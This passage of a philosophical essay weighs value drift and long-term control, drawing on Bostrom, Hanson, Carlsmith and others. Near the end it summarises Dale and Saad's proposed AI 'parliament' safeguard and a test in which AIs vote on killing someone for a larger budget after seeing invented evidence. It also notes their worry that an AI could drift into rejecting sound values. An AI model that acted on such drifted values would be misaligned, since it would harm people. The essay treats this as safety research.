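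In one version of the danger, many people each gain a little from a technology and their combined use of it is ruinous, though no one wants to destroy anything. Bostrom finds it plausible that a gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income would tempt half the world's people to use it. If he is right, appeals to conscience would not stop them. This version is the closest to value drift, in which people might give up things they prize for one small advantage after another.

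Bostrom's general remedy combines much stronger global governance with policing that can stop almost any forbidden act before it happens. At the extreme, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would interpret the recordings, and officers would review anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that the computing power for an AI roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or nearly $88,000 a year if it ran continuously. They report that computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. At those rates, the cost of running even an AI that capable would fall to $140 a year between about 2033 and 2058.

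Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, make people guarded and conventional, and leave the world with a single point of failure. But he says almost nothing more about the drawbacks, explaining that they are already well known. Hanson objected to this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 post on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that Bostrom has long looked for future problems that more governance could solve, and that someone should look just as hard for those it could cause. He also worried about planning around unlikely extremes, citing the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law" and noting that an extreme case for less government may be just as hard to weigh.

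Hanson also doubted that small groups are becoming more dangerous, because he had seen no data showing this. He quoted Sandberg's finding that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar. A reader replied that someone who steals a bomb does not pay what it cost to build. The lack of a trend is good evidence against the claim that the danger is already growing, but weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns a technology that nobody has invented yet.

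Even if the hypothesis is true, it gives only limited support to controlling value drift. Bostrom says it favours the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. Copying oneself, hiring an outside module or working without a break may never be condemned so widely or strongly. A government that could stop the condemned acts could probably stop these too, which is a reason to worry about how it would use that power.

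### The arithmetic of collective suicide

Hanson proposed a harm of his own in "World Government Risks Collective Suicide", a post on Overcoming Bias. He imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person must go about a thousand months in a row without a suicidal mood. A world government would also have to avoid such moods without a break, and for an extremely long time if people hope to last for trillions of years.

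If the chance of failure in each period is *p*, independent of other periods, the chance of surviving *N* periods is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. One reader applied a human suicide rate of 13.42 per 100,000 a year to a world government. At that rate, the government would have a 98.7 per cent chance of lasting a century but only a 26 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a trillion years, it would need to keep its annual risk below about one in 1.4 trillion.

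Other readers found the comparison with moods misleading. A new mood has to last for years before its supporters can win enough elections, and public opinion tends to drift under various pressures rather than jump at random to an extreme. One pointed out that no suicidal cult has come close to taking over a country. Another thought war between states is the main danger, and that a world government would remove it.

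Whether dividing power helps depends on how much damage each government can do. Suppose each government has an independent 1 per cent chance per century of destroying itself. A single world government then has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 centuries. Now suppose ten governments rule separate territories. If each can destroy only its own territory, and survivors resettle any empty land before the next century, the chance that all ten fail in the same century is one in 10²⁰. But if any one government's failure would kill everyone, humanity's chance of lasting 100 centuries falls to about one in 23,000. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for powers too far apart to destroy one another, and weakest for rivals on one planet with weapons that could end civilisation.

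The formula also assumes that *p* is known and constant. Suppose instead that people think they are equally likely to have built a sound government that never fails or a flawed one with a 1 per cent risk of failure per century. The average risk in the first century is 0.5 per cent, and treating that as constant gives a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 centuries. The real chance is about 50 per cent, because a sound government would certainly last that long and a flawed one almost certainly would not. Risk may also fall with experience. If it began at 1 per cent per century and shrank by a tenth each century, the government would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever.

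A government could also end without everyone dying. Hanson makes this point in *Our Likely Future Filter*, another Overcoming Bias post. He thinks it would be quite hard to cause a disaster so severe that no civilisation arose again in the half billion years that Earth can still support one. A full-scale nuclear war today would not be enough. On that view, most of the failures in the formula would be interruptions, though terrible for the people who lived through them.

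### Staying home or spreading out

Hanson et al. (2021), in *If loud aliens explain human earliness, quiet aliens are also rare*, divide civilisations into loud and quiet ones. Loud civilisations expand, change how the regions they occupy look, and prevent life like ours from appearing there. Quiet ones are much harder to see. Hanson thinks humanity will eventually have to choose which kind to be, and that the choice will largely determine whether anyone can control humanity's descendants.

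*Our Likely Future Filter* predicts that if people are fairly free to leave for other stars, their descendants will soon fill a galaxy with enough separate cultures for selection among them to work again. Those who stay behind may later have to fight for control of Earth against "arbitrarily-strange and powerful" relatives. A world government could avoid this by stopping anyone from leaving. Once technological progress had ended, such a government would need to keep its capacities and its hold on Earth, but it would not need to be inventive. Hanson thinks this is the most likely reason humanity would never reach the stars.

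Colonies would end coordination mainly because of distance. Exchanging messages with a colony 25 light years away would take 50 years, and troops sent from Earth would take generations to arrive. Earth could send a governor and a garrison with the first settlers, as a reader of Overcoming Bias imagined, but the garrison's grandchildren would have little reason to obey, and orders to them might be based on 25-year-old news.

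Finnveden and colleagues suggest why settlers might remain loyal without orders. If every ship carried the same stored values and the same means of protecting them, each colony could stay true to the original by itself. Colonies that later met could settle differences by a procedure fixed before departure. Such a civilisation would be loud without changing its values. Hanson considers permanently constrained expeditions but thinks they would be extremely hard to arrange. The disagreement is about how faithfully values can be copied, which was also the weak point in Bostrom's plan for probes with a built-in desire to obey.

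A loud civilisation might also keep a strong government to defend itself against other civilisations. In a 2022 post reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson estimates that a civilisation expanding from Earth would meet others in roughly a billion years. Fear of a war at the border might lead it to tax its interior heavily for a very long time and send the resources to the frontier. He calls this a nightmare because the defences might consume most of what peaceful lives could have used. If people took this threat seriously enough, expansion would not free them from central control.

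Staying home would not preserve a civilisation forever either. Hanson estimates that expanding aliens would reach Earth within about the same billion years and reshape the region to their liking. Humans who had stayed home might leave them some records to study.

States have sometimes chosen not to expand. Ming China built some of the largest fleets the world had seen and sent them as far as East Africa, then gave up the voyages and moved many coastal communities inland. Other countries kept exploring, but a world government could choose not to expand on everyone's behalf.

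Hanson worries both that such a government would rot or destroy itself and that it would last too long. The survival formula counts against the second fear, because a government would need an annual risk of failure below one in 720 million to have an even chance of blocking every departure for half a billion years. Hanson expects the trends towards world government to continue across later civilisations, so a new government might replace each one that fell. But a ship could leave in the gap between them, if anyone then had a working one. Neither of the dangers Hanson fears makes the other more likely, but both could be real, since a government might end badly after ten thousand years or oppress people for a million.

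### Courses between the extremes

People could delay the most dangerous changes without yet choosing between permanent control and none. Bostrom has long argued for slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones, even if people will eventually invent them all. For value drift, this might mean delaying the mass copying of minds until there are rules about who supports the copies. But a delay in one country does little if others go ahead. Bostrom notes that agreements between states can take decades, and that by the time one reluctant nation is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

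The philosopher William MacAskill makes the case for caution in a 2025 series of essays on better futures. *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that events within the lifetimes of people now alive could shape the future permanently, partly because AI could make institutions very durable. MacAskill therefore wants people to keep their options open, including by making some commitments explicitly temporary. For instance, a treaty on the settlement of space might expire after thirty years unless its members renewed it, which would provide order without the first generation deciding for all later ones.

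Such a treaty would also suit part of Hanson's outlook. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of an earlier book, he disagreed with MacAskill about lock-in but endorsed his call for more experiments with policies and institutions. Rules that expire would help with such experiments by giving people a regular occasion to compare results.

The obvious weakness of a temporary arrangement is that those who hold power under it may refuse to give it up. AIs that could faithfully enforce a doctrine could also enforce an expiry date, but having such AIs could tempt rulers to make their power permanent. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to speed up social change so much that people may need very stable institutions just to keep their influence and stay safe for the rest of their own lives. Once those institutions existed, making them last longer might take little extra effort. A ruling group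 could then extend its hold from decades to centuries without deciding to rule forever. The same gradual process could give a whole society time to reflect before it committed itself, so the result depends heavily on who takes part.

Bostrom also considers building a surveillance system and leaving it mostly unused until an emergency. That would save years if a black ball appeared suddenly. He admits this would make oppression more likely, because a later government could switch the system on for its own purposes.

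A minimal order, such as the barely noticeable machine Bostrom imagined as a singleton, could let values change freely and act only when some group threatened to crowd out the rest. In the earlier model of leisured and industrious types, the industrious need about 263 periods to reach 10 per cent of all wealth and another 240 to reach half, so an order that stepped in at 10 per cent would leave people alone for a very long time. Software minds could reach that threshold much sooner. If a group that made up 1 per cent of the population doubled every three days while the number of others stayed the same, it would pass 10 per cent in less than eleven days.

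Interstellar emigration would be the hardest case for a minimal order. The order could watch a group grow on Earth and intervene late, but settlers on their way to other stars might soon be beyond its reach. It would have to hold them back or lock in their values before they left. If Hanson is right that nobody could constrain distant colonies for long, even an order that was lenient about everything else would have to keep people from leaving, which is the power he most fears.

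## Whether descendants with other values are a loss

A power that could hold values steady would be worth its dangers only if value drift destroyed something worth keeping. Suppose that a thousand years from now everyone is contented and productive but has no use for friendship or for music, which they hear as patterned noise. They take pleasure in finishing work well, and they cooperate by inspecting each other's motives and signing contracts. Nobody killed or robbed anyone to cause this change; the last people who liked singing died of old age, and their grandchildren never took it up.

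The peaceful history matters because people easily confuse regret at change with fear of harm. In conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson told Aaronson that people ask whether AIs will share their values when they really want to know whether AIs will wipe them out. He suggested that someone worried about safety in a foreign country should ask whether it has stable law and respects property, not whether its people share their values. Aaronson replied that a Jewish family considering a move back to Europe in the 1930s would have needed to look at the culture as well, because law and culture change together. But even perfect law only protects people from each other, and doesn't settle whether a world without music is worse than one with it.

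Whether our descendants' lives would be "worse" also depends on what we compare them with. Contented workers seem better than a dead planet but worse than equally contented workers who also sing and have friends. Mowshowitz made a similar point when Hanson compared our descendants to grandchildren who use an inheritance in ways their grandparents never intended. A grandparent can be sad about what the heirs did without wishing they had never been born. Bostrom's case for steering depends only on this milder judgement. If the workers could easily have kept friendship, losing it was a waste, even if their lives are well worth living.

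### Four standards

By present values, the workers' world has much that people want, but it also has two large gaps. People today would disagree about how much the gaps matter, but few would say they don't matter at all. Even Hanson might agree that they matter. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he says that he deeply loves his culture's food, festivals and songs, although he now regards that culture as broken, and that he will stay loyal to his loved ones.

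One could judge instead by what people today would value if they knew more and thought for longer. They might conclude that they wanted music only for the calm it brings, which the workers get from their work. Or they might discover that friendship matters to them more than they had realised. Bostrom appeals to this standard when he asks whether we would, upon reflection, favour a world in which alien kinds of mind had replaced human ones. He thinks most people would value such minds only if they could have conscious experience. The workers meet this condition, but Bostrom still calls a world of conscious drudgery "radically impoverished", though he doesn't suppose that the drudges are contented.

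By their own values, the workers lack nothing, and they might see no point in our concerts. But almost any contented population would pass this test. Descendants who sang and had friends would also approve of themselves, so the test gives no reason to prefer either group. Slaves whose owners had bred them to enjoy slavery would pass it too. Hanson gives a reason to distrust such self-approval. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that a change in values usually comes at the end of a fight between factions, and that the winners then explain why everyone should be happy with the result. He asks how far we can trust them. He was talking about his own society, but the same doubt applies to any descendants who judge their world, because they will also be the winners.

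Finally, some things may be good whatever anyone wants. If pleasure is the only such thing, the workers have lost nothing as long as they are as happy as the singers would have been, but if friendship is good in itself, they have lost something important without knowing it. It is hard to find out which is true. Lantz noticed that nobody in Hanson's conversations argued strongly that values improve over time as a kind of law, so he sketched the argument himself. Offered a trip to a random year in history or to the year a century after it, most people would pick the later one. Perhaps better problem-solving brings finer joys and more arrangements from which everybody gains. If so, we would have reason to trust the future, judged by a standard independent of what anyone wants. But someone who prefers 1900 to 1800 may be thinking of anaesthetics rather than moral progress, and grew up with values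 closer to those of 1900.

Much of the disagreement between Hanson and his critics comes from moving between two standards for judging the future. Hanson often points out that descendants will like their own world, while Bostrom and Carlsmith ask whether we would like it on reflection. Both sides could be right about the same future, since descendants could like a world that we, on reflection, would not.

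### Whether a veto would be unfair

*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* argues that most people in the past would have voted against most of the coming changes if they had understood them. If long-term change has been good on the whole, that is partly because they did not foresee it. Hanson told Grace that trying to reduce the risk of descendants forgetting what matters to us seems neither feasible nor fair. He asks why descendants should not choose who they want to become, as we do. Parents raise children to resemble them but also leave some choices to the child. He imagined computer designers in 1960 deciding what every later computer could be like, which strikes nearly everyone as a bad idea.

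These examples seem to rest on the principle that no generation should hold a power over its successors that it is glad its predecessors lacked. The principle is attractive because it treats all generations alike. But being glad of one's own existence is poor evidence, as Carlsmith's example of beings who want to maximise suffering showed. The claim that past change was good on the whole has a similar weakness, because the people who make this claim got their standards from that change.

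It is also hard to say whom a veto would wrong. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. Someone diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. Hanson has described attempts to control future values as brainwashing or lobotomy, but nobody has done either to Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith grants that training an AI today is less like choosing a button, since developers alter an existing system, and he takes the worry about brainwashing more seriously there. Similarly, a parent wrongs nobody by having a musical child instead of an unmusical one, but does wrong a living child by beating them for disliking the piano.

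A fairness argument for future people therefore has to concern either the people who will exist whatever we do, or how much choice future people will have, whoever they are. Hanson's appeal to choice is of the second kind, but it supports unguided competition less than he suggests. Nobody in the example chose to give up friendship. It was lost through selection, because some people in each generation cared less for it, worked longer hours and left more copies or heirs. Everyone might have voted against the result. If fairness means letting descendants decide what they become, it may require limits on competition, which Bostrom wants.

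Each generation's choices also restrict the next. Once the last singers have died, their grandchildren could still read old scores but may be unable to appreciate the music. A generation that wanted to be fair might keep some recordings, or some minds that appreciate music, in case its successors wanted them back, without requiring anyone to listen. The fairness argument is a strong objection to making everybody like music forever, but a much weaker one to passing on a taste, as parents do, or to preventing a change that later people could not undo.

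### A reason for more control

Hanson compared AIs with future humans to ease fears about AI. Carlsmith took the same comparison as a reason to worry about future humans too. If human values were drifting towards a world that we would find worthless even after reflection, he argued, that would call for more control over those values.

The reasoning is valid, and it depends heavily on the words "even after reflection". Someone who merely dislikes the workers' world at first sight doesn't yet have Carlsmith's reason to prevent it. Hanson could reply that we would accept that world if we thought about it properly. That would be an odd defence for him, because he holds that argument has had little influence on how values change. If reasons don't affect drift, it would be a coincidence if drift kept producing values that good reasoning would endorse.

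Carlsmith holds that using more control to avoid a worthless future does not require locking in today's particular opinions, and he wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection. For the workers, this might mean protecting the capacity for attachment while letting later people decide what friendship involves.

Carlsmith also admits that he remains uneasy. Diverting the boulder can look like playing God, or Stalin, and Sally would be furious if she could know. He thinks Hanson is right to notice this discomfort and to connect it with attempts to control AIs, and he doesn't claim to have resolved it. His argument gives a reason for control but doesn't show that it outweighs all the reasons against it, including the chance that whoever has control will reason badly.

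### Not knowing what one values

Hanson also questions whether people can insist on preserving their fundamental goals when they are unsure what those goals are. He asked Grace how she could tell that an AI was acting for the wrong reasons if she did not know her own. He also asked whether she would be horrified to learn that a wish for respect and status explained most of her behaviour. If not, he could not see why an AI with the same motive should horrify her.

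According to Lantz, Grace answered by describing a world in which nothing ever happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger. She was fairly sure that this world would lack whatever she cares about, even though she wasn't sure what that is. The inference is sound, just as a doctor can rule out a broken leg before working out what is wrong with a patient. Grace added that a person might look from the outside like something trying to raise a number and still enjoy the experience. A process with no experience would lack that enjoyment, so the ledger world would be no better even if her own motives were less noble than she thought.

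Mowshowitz replied more generally that it is good to favour some outcomes over others, and that indifference to all the ways the universe might turn out would be worse. This is fair, because uncertainty about what matters is also a reason to be careful about losing things. People who do not know whether friendship is basic to them do not know that they can do without it. Hanson's argument gives them a reason not to fix a list of values permanently, and an equally good reason not to let items on the list disappear unexamined.

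### How abstractly to state what must survive

No principle determines how abstractly to describe values, which makes it hard to say what must survive, just as it made value drift hard to measure. Hanson's levels range from one song to anything that allows skill and expression as music does. He connects the problem to how economists infer preferences from choices. Someone who pays more for one concert than for another reveals a preference between concerts, but their choices reveal almost nothing about whether the universe needs music, because they have never faced a choice like that. Hanson said he has no strong feelings about such distant options.

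Past choices are only one kind of evidence, though. People can also imagine a case, compare it with others and listen to arguments, which is how they decide most moral questions that are new to them. Grace's answer to the missing principle was that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. This doesn't solve Hanson's problem, because it doesn't establish which rung matters, but it does show that the problem is less damaging than it looks. A person can value more than one rung, caring a little about the song and much more about music.

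They can also treat the question as an ordinary uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that music itself matters, that only something like music matters, and that neither does. If descendants replaced music with intricate games of skill, that person should think there is a one in three chance that something important has been lost. For the workers, who have neither music nor anything like it, the chance is two in three. The ladder makes the first case hard to judge, but the second much less so, because the workers have lost every rung that Hanson mentions.

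Describing values abstractly enough can make any loss seem to disappear. Friendship is a kind of affection, affection is a kind of cooperation, and cooperation is a kind of complex interaction, which the unconscious modules Bostrom imagines would have in abundance. When Hanson says that some version of laughter and love should last because they are useful, people object that our descendants must love and laugh as we do. This objection is petty if it concerns the sound of a laugh, but central if "some version of love" means a contract that neither side can break.

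Aaronson suggested a different test, based on continuity. He has almost nothing in common with himself at the age of two, but he can identify with that child through a chain of later selves, each of whom could identify with the one before. He thought people would likewise accept a very different future if each generation changed by only 1 per cent. At that rate, about 37 per cent of the original values would remain after 100 generations, and less than 1 per cent after 459 generations, or roughly 11,500 years at 25 years per generation. Continuity makes such a change easier to accept because each generation recognises its children, but it does not show that the result is good. The workers' world could easily have come about in this way. Hanson replied that each new version of an AI will differ only slightly from the one before, so the test can accept humans and reject AIs only if AIs change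 in jumps.

### Fertile and infertile factions

Hanson's most original argument concerns partiality, or favouring one's own side of some difference between people or minds. He accepts that everyone needs some partialities, since nobody can promote everything at once. He calls a faction "fertile" if promoting it helps spread its supporters' own genes or ideas, as with a person's family, region or race. A person's own generation is an "infertile" faction, because favouring it over later ones gains them no descendants.

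He also counts people on Earth, as opposed to people in space, as an infertile faction. Suppose there are 10 billion people, all on Earth, and 10 million of them belong to one extended family. A ban on leaving would keep Earth dominant and the family at 10 million. If people may leave and space eventually holds 990 billion, a family with its proportional share of the settlers grows to a billion. The family makes up 0.1 per cent of the whole population either way, but under the ban it has 990 million fewer members.

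In the Quillette essay, Hanson allows an exception for people who expect their descendants to do badly in space. If the family were only 0.01 per cent of the settlers, it would have 109 million members and its share would fall to about 0.011 per cent. Whether that is a success depends on whether the family cares about numbers or influence, and Hanson's idea of adaptiveness covers both.

Hanson then compares the difference between biological and artificial minds to that between Earth and space. AIs do not yet occupy most of the range of possible minds, but they can carry a human lineage into it if people accept them as descendants. Mowshowitz objected that AIs will never have our genes, whereas settlers in space would. The comparison therefore works only for those who, like Hanson, count culture as inheritance. Even then, it fits some people better than others, because AIs that learn from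 written text will inherit a great deal from a widely read novelist but very little from someone whose language has hardly any books.

The larger difficulty is that the partialities that favour fertility often differ from those people morally endorse. Hanson suggested that if a theory predicts that he should favour certain groups, and he does favour them, he might be willing to keep that partiality. But he also told Aaronson that modern society has strong norms against favouring one's own race, gender or profession, although selection could favour some of these preferences. Most people think those norms are an improvement. They also admire loyalties that don't help anyone's lineage, such as spending one's savings to protect whales.

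Aaronson said that deciding which partialities to have requires moral reasoning and cannot be settled by appeal to evolution. Hanson replied that an evolutionary reason could be a moral reason. That could be true if promoting one's lineage is good, but whether it is good was part of their disagreement.

Hanson's argument is stronger when he asks for consistency. He told Mowshowitz that people demand far more loyalty and similarity from AIs than from their grandchildren. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, attributes this partly to prejudice against minds made of metal and partly to a fear of change worsened by ignorance. Mowshowitz defended the stricter standard for AIs by saying that being a biological human goes together with other things he cares about. He likes the idea of people in space, but he would worry if they gave up music and art and came back powerful enough to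 dominate everyone else.

This defence treats biology as a sign of what matters. The sign could mislead, because the contented workers could all be biological humans and an AI might one day enjoy music and have friends. Mowshowitz therefore justifies caution about AIs until people know more about them, but concedes that biology does not matter in itself. Bostrom agrees, and Carlsmith says that even the writers most worried about AI do not care what a mind is made of.

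Carlsmith adds that drawing lines between kinds of thing is not wrong in itself. Everyone needs some account of why it is all right to eat apples but not babies, or to own a laptop but not a slave. People usually say racism is wrong because it ignores something its victims share with everyone else, such as being persons or being able to suffer. On that account, favoring one group over another is arbitrary when it rests on an irrelevant difference. Lacking friendship might be a relevant difference, but living later or being made of silicon probably is not.

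Aaronson also distinguished wanting one's group to dominate from wanting it to survive, and expected far more people to support the second. Someone who objects to the workers' world could therefore ask only that friendship survive somewhere. Bostrom asks for more, because he also counts the resources that friendless agents use up as a loss.

### Fitness and worth

Hanson thinks that a creature loyal mainly to its lineage will outcompete one loyal to its present form, because the first is willing to adapt. This is plausible as a prediction. A family that supports all its heirs will probably outgrow one that disinherits those who don't share its tastes.

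Bostrom's plague analogy shows why such a prediction doesn't settle what to want. In discussing whether to let evolution take its course, he imagines someone comforted by the thought that fitter agents are worthier owners of the world's resources. Few people would say this openly, but he suspects that related ideas survive in people's respect for the natural order or for whoever wins. He asks the reader to imagine a plague that kills all mammals. The germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would think that this made the outcome good.

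The plague example refutes the claim that fitness is enough to make an outcome good. Hanson seldom makes that claim, so the example counts against him only where he treats the fertility of a preference as a reason to endorse it. It also doesn't show that the workers are like the plague. Germs feel nothing, while the workers enjoy their lives, and most readers would judge the two outcomes very differently. That judgment relies on some standard other than fitness, which supports Bostrom, but the standard may also count considerably in the workers' favor, which helps Hanson.

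Hanson's own ladder is also a problem for loyalty to a lineage. A person might want to preserve an exact sequence of DNA, a few family traits, the human species, or anything that descends from what humans did. No principle determines where to stop here either. Loyalty at the bottom of this ladder means resisting most change, while loyalty at the top is compatible with losing every trait the lineage ever had, which makes it hard to say what the person is loyal to. If the lack of a stopping point is a reason to worry less about music, it is an equally good reason to worry less about descendants.

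### Whether their origin undermines our values

Several of Hanson's arguments rest on the thought that people would take their values less seriously if they understood where those values came from. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain it with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they once took a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true by luck, but the person no longer has grounds for holding it, because the pill would have produced it even if it were false.

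A debunking argument replaces the pill with natural selection. Its premises are that selection shaped our values and that selection does not track what is really good. Its conclusion is that those values lack justification. In the example, people may prize friendship only because their ancestors needed allies, and they would have needed allies just as much if friendship had no value in itself. The strong feeling that the workers are missing something would then be poor evidence that they are.

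The argument threatens the claim that friendship is good regardless of how anyone feels about it. It does not threaten the more limited claim that the workers' world lacks what people now want, because people still want those things, wherever the wants came from.

One response is that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. Dale and Saad compare morality on this view to etiquette. Nobody tries to debunk table manners by pointing out that they could have been different, because everyone knows that people's attitudes determine what good manners are. The philosopher Sharon Street holds a view of this sort, in which moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. But Dale and Saad show that such a view does not protect every value from debunking. For example, if the procedure would drop the belief that wasting food is always wrong once it included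 the facts about how that belief evolved, those facts count against the belief even though moral facts depend on attitudes.

If moral facts depend on attitudes, it also matters whose attitudes count. The workers' attitudes would support different moral facts from ours, so friendship would be valuable by our standards and worthless by theirs, and neither side would be mistaken. This makes it harder to accuse the workers of error, but it gives us no reason to adopt their view in advance.

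Some debunking arguments apply to all values at once. Dale and Saad describe an ambitious version, which concludes that our values are deeply and irremediably mistaken because evolution produced them without tracking moral truth. This goes further than the pill example, which shows only that a belief lacks support. It would also leave everyone unable to make even a reasonable guess about what is good. Falling back on "whatever the true moral theory says" does not help, because choosing that rule is also a value judgement. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments arguably the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up so many beliefs at once. Other philosophers object that the same reasoning would undermine non-moral beliefs too.

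Even if the ambitious argument succeeded, it would not favour accepting value drift. Selection or training would have produced the descendants' values too, so we would have no more reason to think those values correct than our own. A wish for drift to continue would be unsupported too.

Adaptiveness does particularly badly on the test as an ultimate standard. Selection would give creatures a preference for their own lineage whether or not lineages had any value, just as the pill would produce the belief about baobabs whether or not it was true. Hanson treats the fact that evolution predicts a preference as a possible reason to endorse it, while a debunker treats it as a reason for suspicion. Anyone who uses evolution both to cast doubt on a love of music and to support a love of descendants has to explain the difference.

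Hanson's one good reply is to recommend adaptiveness purely as a means, since values that die with their holders achieve nothing later. Debunking does not undermine this advice, because it is about cause and effect. But advice about means gives neither the workers nor us any reason to think friendship was dispensable. It implies only that friendship will disappear unless it belongs to something that competes well.

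Arguments against particular values are narrower and harder to dismiss. Dale and Saad cite François Jaquet's argument that preferring one's own species comes from tribal tendencies and is unjustified. If Jaquet is right, this supports Hanson's complaint about favouring biological humans. They also cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undercuts selfish values but not impartial concern for everyone's good. This helps Hanson less, because special concern for one's own lineage seems closer to selfishness than to impartial concern. It is also unclear how far to take such arguments. Dale and Saad warn that an AI that had learned to reject tribal attitudes might go on to reject well-founded beliefs about the importance of friends and family, which is close to what happened to the workers.

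### Acting without an answer

Dale and Saad think an AI responding to debunking arguments should err towards changing its values too little rather than too much. A wrong response could make almost any powerful and otherwise safe AI dangerous, but a correct one would not make a dangerous AI safe. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from most mistakes but must not adopt aims that would ruin the rest of its life. The same reasoning gives a society some grounds for keeping friendship while its value is in doubt. People can drop friendship later if it turns out to be worthless, but if they lose the capacity for it and that turns out to be a mistake, they may never want it back.

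Dale and Saad also sketch a safeguard, a "parliament" of AIs with very different moral outlooks that may act only when its members largely agree. In a trial they propose, the members would see invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to any moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent it. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the design assumes that doing nothing for a while is safer than acting, which is false of a car on a motorway. It may also be false of value drift, because selection would go on changing the population while the members argued, so keeping values as they are might require action.

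Uncertainty about the four standards is at least a reason to keep friendship when doing so sacrifices nothing else of value. Suppose someone thinks that contentment may be all that matters, but also that friendship may matter in itself. Contented workers with friends do as well as equally contented workers without them on the first view, and better on the second, so this person can prefer the workers with friends without deciding which view is true.

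The choice becomes hard when friendship slows growth. If it cut growth from 10 per cent a period to 9, a population that gave it up would be about nine times as large after 240 periods as one that kept it. Someone who cares about total contentment might then prefer the friendless world, while someone who thinks friendship is central to a good life might not. Bostrom's stated aim is to maximise the resources of eudaemonic agents, and the workers, who pursue nothing but their work for its own sake, are probably not eudaemonic. Taken literally, that aim would give their contentment no weight, although they are conscious and he elsewhere treats consciousness as what makes a mind's welfare matter.
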